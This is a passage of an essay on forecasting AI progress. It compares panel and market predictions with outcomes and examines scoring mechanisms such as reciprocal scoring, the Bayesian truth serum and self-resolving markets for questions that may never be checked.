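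### Eighteen months of underestimates

FRI now surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, later compared its forecasts and others with what happened. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that AI experts also underestimated it, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The comparison includes two of Todd's own forecasts, which were higher than most.

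| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
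| Share of work tasks done with AI help by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Mathematics produced the largest surprise. In late 2024, the median AI researcher in a survey of more than 1,000 expected AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with $1 million prizes, in about 2054. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve one by 2040, or about 6% a year if spread evenly. AI agents at OpenAI solved one in September 2026, with a computer-checked proof.

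The same few advances in AI raised the test scores, the revenue and the mathematics results, so a list of ten underestimates may reflect only one or two mistakes. But most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

Some forecasts overestimated the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, describes AI automating its own development within three years. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to 75%. However, the scenario underestimated revenue, projecting $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

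### The panel and Kalshi in the same week

LEAP asked about AGI in a survey that opened on April 20, 2026, one day before the date of the Kalshi prices described earlier. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert saw an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do agree by then, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Multiplying the 80% and 25% medians gives a rough overall chance of 20% by 2039.

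Kalshi's price for any company announcing AGI before 2031 was 62 cents, three times the panel's figure for a deadline eight or nine years later.

Different definitions probably explain much of the gap. The panel's AGI must outperform 90% of human professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their tasks, at no more than five times the cost. Kalshi's contract requires only an announcement. A bias toward 50% can't explain the gap, because it would make a price of 62 cents too low. Overeager Yes buyers could have raised the price, and the panel may have been too cautious.

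The panel was cautious on a question that is easier to check. In the same survey, it forecast the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 when the survey opened. On May 8, before the survey closed, the evaluator METR reported a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

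A sponsor could settle much of the disagreement by asking both groups the same question. Kalshi could list a contract on the METR measure, or LEAP could ask when a company will announce AGI. Any remaining difference would come from beliefs or the market's distortions, not from the wording.

### Would larger rewards have helped?

Forecasters have little financial reason to be careful. Under a Brier rule, an error of ten percentage points raises the expected penalty by only 0.01, so a forecaster with $100 at stake on a question loses $1 on average. Todd describes the LEAP forecasts as rushed, and at least one mistake looks avoidable, because Todd had not fully appreciated that a rise in a test score from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

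The other mistake was harder to avoid. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress of the previous year would continue, and Todd's forecasts often assumed a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. The evidence supported both views, so paying for a more careful reading of it was less likely to help.

Averaging forecasts doesn't remove an error that all the forecasters share. Suppose each forecaster is typically off by 20 points because of independent errors and by another 15 because of a shared belief. The average of 100 forecasts is still off by about 15 points. If traders held the same belief, the market price would reflect it too.

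Choosing different participants might have helped more, though it is easier to know whom to choose in hindsight. Company leaders' forecasts were closest in Todd's comparison, but they had a commercial interest in sounding optimistic. Markets also have a selection problem, because participants choose whether to trade, and people who expect AGI soon may prefer to buy AI stocks instead.

### AI forecasters and the best people

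*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, July 2025) found that the best language models beat the Metaculus crowd on 464 questions but were well behind expert forecasters. Most of the gap with the experts had closed by the following summer.

Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of its ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals' lead fell from 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 that summer. The summer lead could easily have been due to chance. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots did worse than the ten best, trailing the professionals by 12 points.

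The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) reported in July 2026 that the accuracy of several AI systems on ForecastBench was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). FRI had projected in October 2025 that this would happen in late 2026.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the result in *Not So Fast* (2026). It objects that FRI last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024 and has to estimate how they would do on newer questions. FRI acknowledges this weakness and planned a new round for fall 2026. The objection doesn't apply to Metaculus' competitions, where people and bots forecast at the same time. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in one of these competitions in August. De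 Neufville works with a company that enters such agents.

These results come mostly from questions that resolve soon. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) points out that the benchmark's resolved questions lean toward the shortest horizons. An AI system that matches superforecasters on next month's news may forecast the pace of AI no better than they did.

However, AI forecasts are very cheap. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that hiring a team of superforecasters for one problem costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks. In Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), the 15 best bots in a fall 2025 tournament cost about $1.40 per question to run, not counting the time people took to build them. At that price, daily forecasts on the OpenAI contract for its remaining 1,294 days would cost a sponsor about $1,800.

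## Paying for forecasts that may never be checked

A tournament can score a forecast only once someone knows the answer. For some questions about AI, that may not happen in time to pay anyone. The answer may be 70 years away, people may still disagree about whether AGI has arrived, or AI may have killed both the forecasters and the sponsor. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann 2024) gives a smaller version of the extinction problem. If a firm will pay a forecaster next quarter for estimating its chance of bankruptcy, the forecaster does best by answering zero, because the firm can pay only if it survives.

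A small chance that a forecast will be checked is enough to keep forecasters honest. If a safety test is too expensive to run on 20 AI models, a sponsor can collect forecasts for all 20, test one model at random and pay 20 times the usual reward for that forecast. If the sponsor can't test even one, it has to score forecasts against something other than the outcome, usually other people's forecasts. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 ways of doing this and does not yet recommend any of them, because the evidence is sparse and participants rarely understand the rules.

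### Predicting the other team

Reciprocal scoring is one of the simpler methods. An organizer recruits forecasters with good records, splits them into two teams that can't communicate, and asks each person to predict the other team's median forecast. The closest predictions earn the most. The organizer can pay as soon as the forecasts are in, even if the question is about extinction.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, use an example to show when paying people to match each other's forecasts produces careful ones. Three people estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. Each of these is an equilibrium, since nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if everyone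 knows that at least one person always does the serious modeling, and expects anyone who does it to reach the same number, only 500 million remains an equilibrium.

In Karger and colleagues' model, a forecaster who cares about both the truth and the prize reports a weighted average of their own estimate and the answer they expect from others. Someone might put the chance of extinction from AI at 20% but expect the other team's median to be 5%. If the prize matters three times as much to them as the truth, they report about 9%. The model's assumption that forecasters have no reason to expect others to disagree with them rules out this gap between estimate and report, but forecasters who study AI risk carefully do disagree.

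Private information creates the same temptation. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 members has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the team will miss it only 0.5% of the time. But whoever finds it still has to persuade enough teammates to move the median.

For the main experiment, in June 2021, Karger and colleagues recruited 1,284 people online to forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, that could be checked less than four weeks later. They told one group that Brier scores would decide the prizes, and another that prizes would go to the people whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. A control group could win prizes only by lottery. The table shows each group's median error, in standard deviations from the control group's average, so lower is better.

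| Scoring | Error of the central forecast | Error across the full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| None | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Reciprocal scoring clearly beat no scoring. It matched Brier scoring on the central forecasts and did slightly worse on the full range. Lehmann points out that these participants were predicting superforecasters, not a team like their own. They may have assumed that the superforecasters would be close to the truth, which would have given them a stronger reason to look for it. Two equally uncertain teams predicting each other's views on extinction would have less reason to make that assumption.

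In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) nevertheless argued for using the method on such questions. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did so later that year, but nobody can check whether the method made its extinction forecasts more accurate.

### Answers that are more common than expected

The Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, pays people for giving an answer that turns out to be more common than the group predicted. Each person answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts what share of the others will choose each answer. An answer then earns:

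ln(actual share who chose it / average predicted share)

The average here is the geometric mean. People earn a separate score for the accuracy of their predictions.

Suppose a survey asks forecasters whether AI has more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe this century. They all start out believing that either 60% or 20% of forecasters will find the evidence worrying, and that the two figures are equally likely. Each then studies the evidence. Those who find it worrying take their reaction as a sign that many others will too. By Bayes' rule, they now put a 75% chance on the 60% figure, so they predict that 50% of forecasters will answer Yes. Those who are not worried predict 33%. If everyone is honest, the scores are as follows.

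| Share who are worried | Score for Yes | Score for No |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | +0.34 | −0.34 |
| 20% | −0.59 | +0.24 |

A worried person expects to score 0.11 by answering Yes (0.75 × 0.34 − 0.25 × 0.59) and −0.19 by answering No. Someone who isn't worried expects −0.28 for Yes and 0.05 for No. Each person expects to do best by answering honestly, provided the others do too and they all started with the same beliefs.

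The scores can be nonsensical when people didn't start with the same beliefs, and people who disagree about AI probably didn't. Lehmann describes a survey of experts on long-term energy prices in Australia. A forecast that oil would rise by 11% to 25% scored well, and so did a forecast of 51% or more, but a forecast of 26% to 50% got a negative score. If the scores had tracked closeness to the true price, the middle forecast could not have ranked below both of the others.

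Most experiments on the truth serum told participants that honest answers would earn the most, without testing the formula itself. This assurance can work well. In one study, people gave away 44% of their earnings when the donation was real, but said they would give 77% when it was hypothetical. With the assurance, the hypothetical figure fell to 47%. The assurance is not strictly true, though, because honesty pays best only if other people are honest too.

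People who understand a payment rule may learn to exploit it. In an online experiment with a related method, players repeatedly reported private signals and earned money based on how their reports compared with other players' reports. They soon coordinated on false reports that paid more, while a group paid a flat fee reported more honestly. But reporting a signal took no effort in that game, so a flat fee might do worse when forecasters have to do research.

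### Markets that settle on their last forecast

In the market proposed by Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and report their own. After each report, the market ends with a small fixed probability. The last few traders, k of them, get a flat fee. Everyone else earns:

b × [r ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))]

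Here q₀ is the forecast before a trade, q is the forecast after it, and r is the last forecast before the market ended. This is Hanson's logarithmic rule with r in place of the outcome. With b at $1,000, a trader who moves the forecast from 50% to 80% earns $54 if the last forecast is 70%. Moving it to 70% instead would have earned them $82.

The gap of k traders is meant to stop traders from misleading the person whose report sets their payment. In Srinivasan and colleagues' example, the forecast is 50%, and a trader receives news that lowers their estimate to 49%. Other news could have raised it to 99%. The next trader knows almost nothing, so if the first trader pretends to have the good news and reports 99%, the next trader believes it and reports about 99% too. If that second report settles the market, the lie earns about $637, compared with less than $1 for the truth. When many better-informed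 traders report between the first trader and the one whose report settles the market, their evidence outweighs the lie.

The main theorem is that honesty is a strict perfect Bayesian equilibrium if k is large enough. This means that a trader who expects everyone else to be honest, and who updates on their reports by Bayes' rule, will earn less on average by lying. The required k can be small, and the formula gives six if each trader has one clue that is right 70% of the time. Traders could instead all repeat the same forecast, but then almost all of those scored against the last report would earn nothing.

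The theorem assumes that traders are rational, are indifferent to risk and start with the same beliefs. It also assumes that their clues are independent once the outcome is fixed. AGI forecasters rely on much of the same public evidence, so six reports may provide only one independent clue.

*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) adds two more requirements that may not be met: traders must not care about the outcome, and their forecasts must not affect it. An investor in AI companies might want the published risk to look low, and a high forecast could prompt governments to act. The last trader also has a lot of power over what the others earn. *Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes letting traders submit evidence that helps settle the contract, but cautions that the usual guarantees of honest checking don't straightforwardly apply when the people who check the evidence can also trade.

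Experiments have tested only simpler versions. In one that Lehmann describes, people traded play money on the share of black balls in an urn. Markets that settled on their own closing price were as accurate as ordinary ones, but few participants passed a test of the rules, so they may have traded as if the market were ordinary. In a smaller study of 78 people, self-settling markets did slightly worse than an ordinary market and no better than chance on yes/no questions.

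### Contracts that pay next year's price

A chain of markets shortens each trader's wait while still tying prices to the true outcome. In a chain on AGI by 2037, a contract sold in 2027 would pay its holders the next contract's price in 2028, and that contract would pay the following one's price in 2029. Only the last contract would pay out based on whether AGI had arrived.

This doesn't remove the cost of waiting. Suppose everyone agrees that the chance is 60% and requires a return of 4% a year. In the final year, a buyer would pay at most 57.7 cents for Yes. A year earlier, a buyer who expects to collect 57.7 cents would pay at most 55.5. For the first of ten contracts, the limit is 40.5 cents, the same as for a single ten-year contract.

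A chain can also stay wrong for years. If the price is 30 cents and a trader expects it to be 30 cents next year, buying now earns nothing, however likely AGI is. The trader can profit from the error only by buying again every year until the end, which locks up the money the whole time. A chain works better if traders correct their opinions gradually, since a rise from 30 to 40 cents within the first year would earn the buyer 33%.

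The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists quick resolution and probable resolution among the conditions for a successful prediction market. A chain offers quick resolution, at least in theory, but it can't make resolution more probable. Some AI contracts, such as one on how AGI will affect wages, would refund everyone unless AGI arrives in time. If the chance of that is 20%, a trader who spends $1,000 on research must expect to make $5,000 when AGI does arrive in time, just to break even. Mowshowitz says enough liquidity can make up for slow resolution, but the AGI markets don't have enough.

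### Near events that change the long-run forecast

A sponsor can instead run a market on an event that will happen or not within a year or two and that would change people's minds about the distant question. An example is whether an AI system will, by the end of 2027, complete month-long software tasks at least 80% of the time. Suppose the market price is 40 cents, and a panel gives AGI a 70% chance of arriving by 2035 if the event happens and a 30% chance if it doesn't. The combined forecast is:

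0.40 × 70% + 0.60 × 30% = 46%

If the price later rises to 60 cents, the forecast rises to 54% without anyone having to hold a contract until 2035.

The event has to be uncertain, and the two conditional forecasts have to be far apart. If the panel is right, learning the answer improves the expected Brier score of the AGI forecast by 0.40 × 0.60 × (0.70 − 0.30)², or about 0.038. An event that moved the forecast only to 49% or 44% would improve it by 0.0006, so a market on it would hardly be worth the subsidy. Like any stand-in for AGI, the event could also stop being informative, for example if a laboratory trained a model specifically for the software tasks.

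The market checks the 40%, but nobody can check the 70% and the 30% before 2035. Choice-matching is meant to reward honesty about the distant event by using the near one. In Lehmann's example, forecasters predict what share of the world's energy will come from fusion in 2100 and whether a company will reach a fusion milestone by 2030. Part of each forecaster's reward depends on the accuracy of their own 2030 forecast, and the rest depends on the accuracy of the 2030 forecasts from others who gave the same answer about 2100. A skeptic expects other skeptics to be right about 2030, so they do best by answering honestly about 2100.

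This works only if people believe that views on the two questions are correlated. A study in Warsaw paired a question about paying for solar panels with one about donating to reforestation. Only 54% of respondents thought that support for one went with support for the other, and 25% thought the opposite. Someone who expected rapid AI progress until 2030 and then a long plateau would want to join a group whose long-term forecast they reject.

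Conditional forecasts are more dangerous when people use them to choose a policy. A conditional market refunds all trades if its condition isn't met. Suppose traders forecast the probability of an AI catastrophe in two such markets, one for if governments agree to pause AI development and one for if they don't. The table gives the true probabilities, which depend on whether warning signs appear first.

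| | Warning signs (30% chance) | No warning signs (70% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that governments agree to a pause | 80% | 10% |
| Chance of catastrophe with a pause | 10% | 1% |
| Chance of catastrophe without one | 20% | 2% |

The pause halves the risk in both cases. But governments mostly pause when they are already in danger, so the chance of catastrophe is 8.0% given a pause and 3.6% given no pause. Accurate markets would therefore make the pause look harmful, even if a catastrophe had no effect on the value of money. If governments decided by lottery whether to pause, the chance would be 3.7% with a pause and 7.4% without.

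Karger and colleagues make the same point about mask mandates, which governments are more likely to impose when many people are dying. Scott Alexander highlights this argument against conditional markets in *Mantic Monday 11/15*. Karger and colleagues would instead ask forecasters to assume that the government adopts the policy immediately and that nothing else changes. No event can settle such a question, so they pay for answers using reciprocal scoring.

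### Judges who know how it turned out

Another proposal is to store today's risk estimates and let people in the future judge them. Manifold's *If humanity survives this century, what beta will we retroactively assign* is one of two paired play-money questions that close in 2100. A panel of experts will then estimate how likely it was, as of January 2024, that humanity would survive until 2100.

The experts will give their estimate as a beta distribution, whose two parameters work like counts of successes and failures. For example, 9 successes and 2 failures give an average chance of survival of 9/11, or 82%. Since the experts will know that humanity survived, the rules subtract one success, which lowers the average to 8/10, or 80%.

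This correction is too small if the experts have learned a lot by 2100. Suppose the world is equally likely to be fragile, with a 50% chance of surviving, or robust, with a 99% chance. An honest estimate today is 74.5%. By 2100 the experts know which kind of world they live in, and subtracting one success hardly changes a confident estimate. Robust worlds survive more often, so about two-thirds of the panels that meet will be in one. The average estimate among these panels is 82.6%, and a forecaster who wants to match it has to overstate the chance of survival by about eight points.

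The wait is also very long. To someone who requires a 4% annual return, a $1,000 prize paid in 2100 is worth less than $60 today. The question had attracted three traders.

Judging the estimates soon after AGI arrives could shorten the wait. Judges could read laboratories' internal records, look for near misses, and use AI systems to work out how great the danger had been. But the prize would mean little to people who expect AGI to come late or to kill them, so the contest would mostly attract people who expect it to come soon and go well.

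### When everyone makes the same mistake

Forecasters can agree with each other and all be wrong. In August 2020, Karger and colleagues tried reciprocal scoring on two teams of about a dozen people with excellent forecasting records. The teams estimated how 13 policies would affect US deaths from COVID-19. Although the teams had no contact, they ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for 2020. Their combined median forecast without any new policy was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. The actual figures were nearly 379,000 in 2020 and almost 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021.

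Reciprocal scoring can also penalize the more accurate forecaster. Suppose one forecaster in the persuasion tournament had given AI a 50% chance of gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, when the superforecasters' median was 2.3%. AI did reach gold, so under a Brier rule that forecaster's penalty would have been 0.25 and the typical superforecaster's 0.95. Under a reciprocal rule that penalized squared distance from the superforecasters' median, the forecaster would have lost 0.23 and the typical superforecaster almost nothing.

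Self-resolving markets have the same weakness, because they pay traders based on the last trader's forecast. If that trader shares a common error, the others are paid for sharing it. In a chain of markets, the final contract would expose the error, but only after years in which traders could profit by going along with it.

The truth serum's second question can help if some forecasters see a danger that the rest have missed, but not if nobody has noticed it. Suppose 40% see the danger, and the group on average predicts that only 25% will report one. The minority answer is then more common than expected, which suggests that it rests on information the majority lacks. Prelec and others later turned this idea into a way of picking the best answer. Lehmann reports that this method beat majority voting in their own tests but did little better than simpler methods in several other tests.

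A near-term event can reveal a shared error about the next two years. If forecasters had priced the software milestone at 5 cents and it happened, they would know that they had underestimated the pace of progress. But the event would not test their estimate that AGI by 2035 is 70% likely if the milestone is reached. If humanity survives AGI, judges afterward would have evidence that today's forecasters lack, but even a complete record might not show whether the risk had been 2% or 20%.
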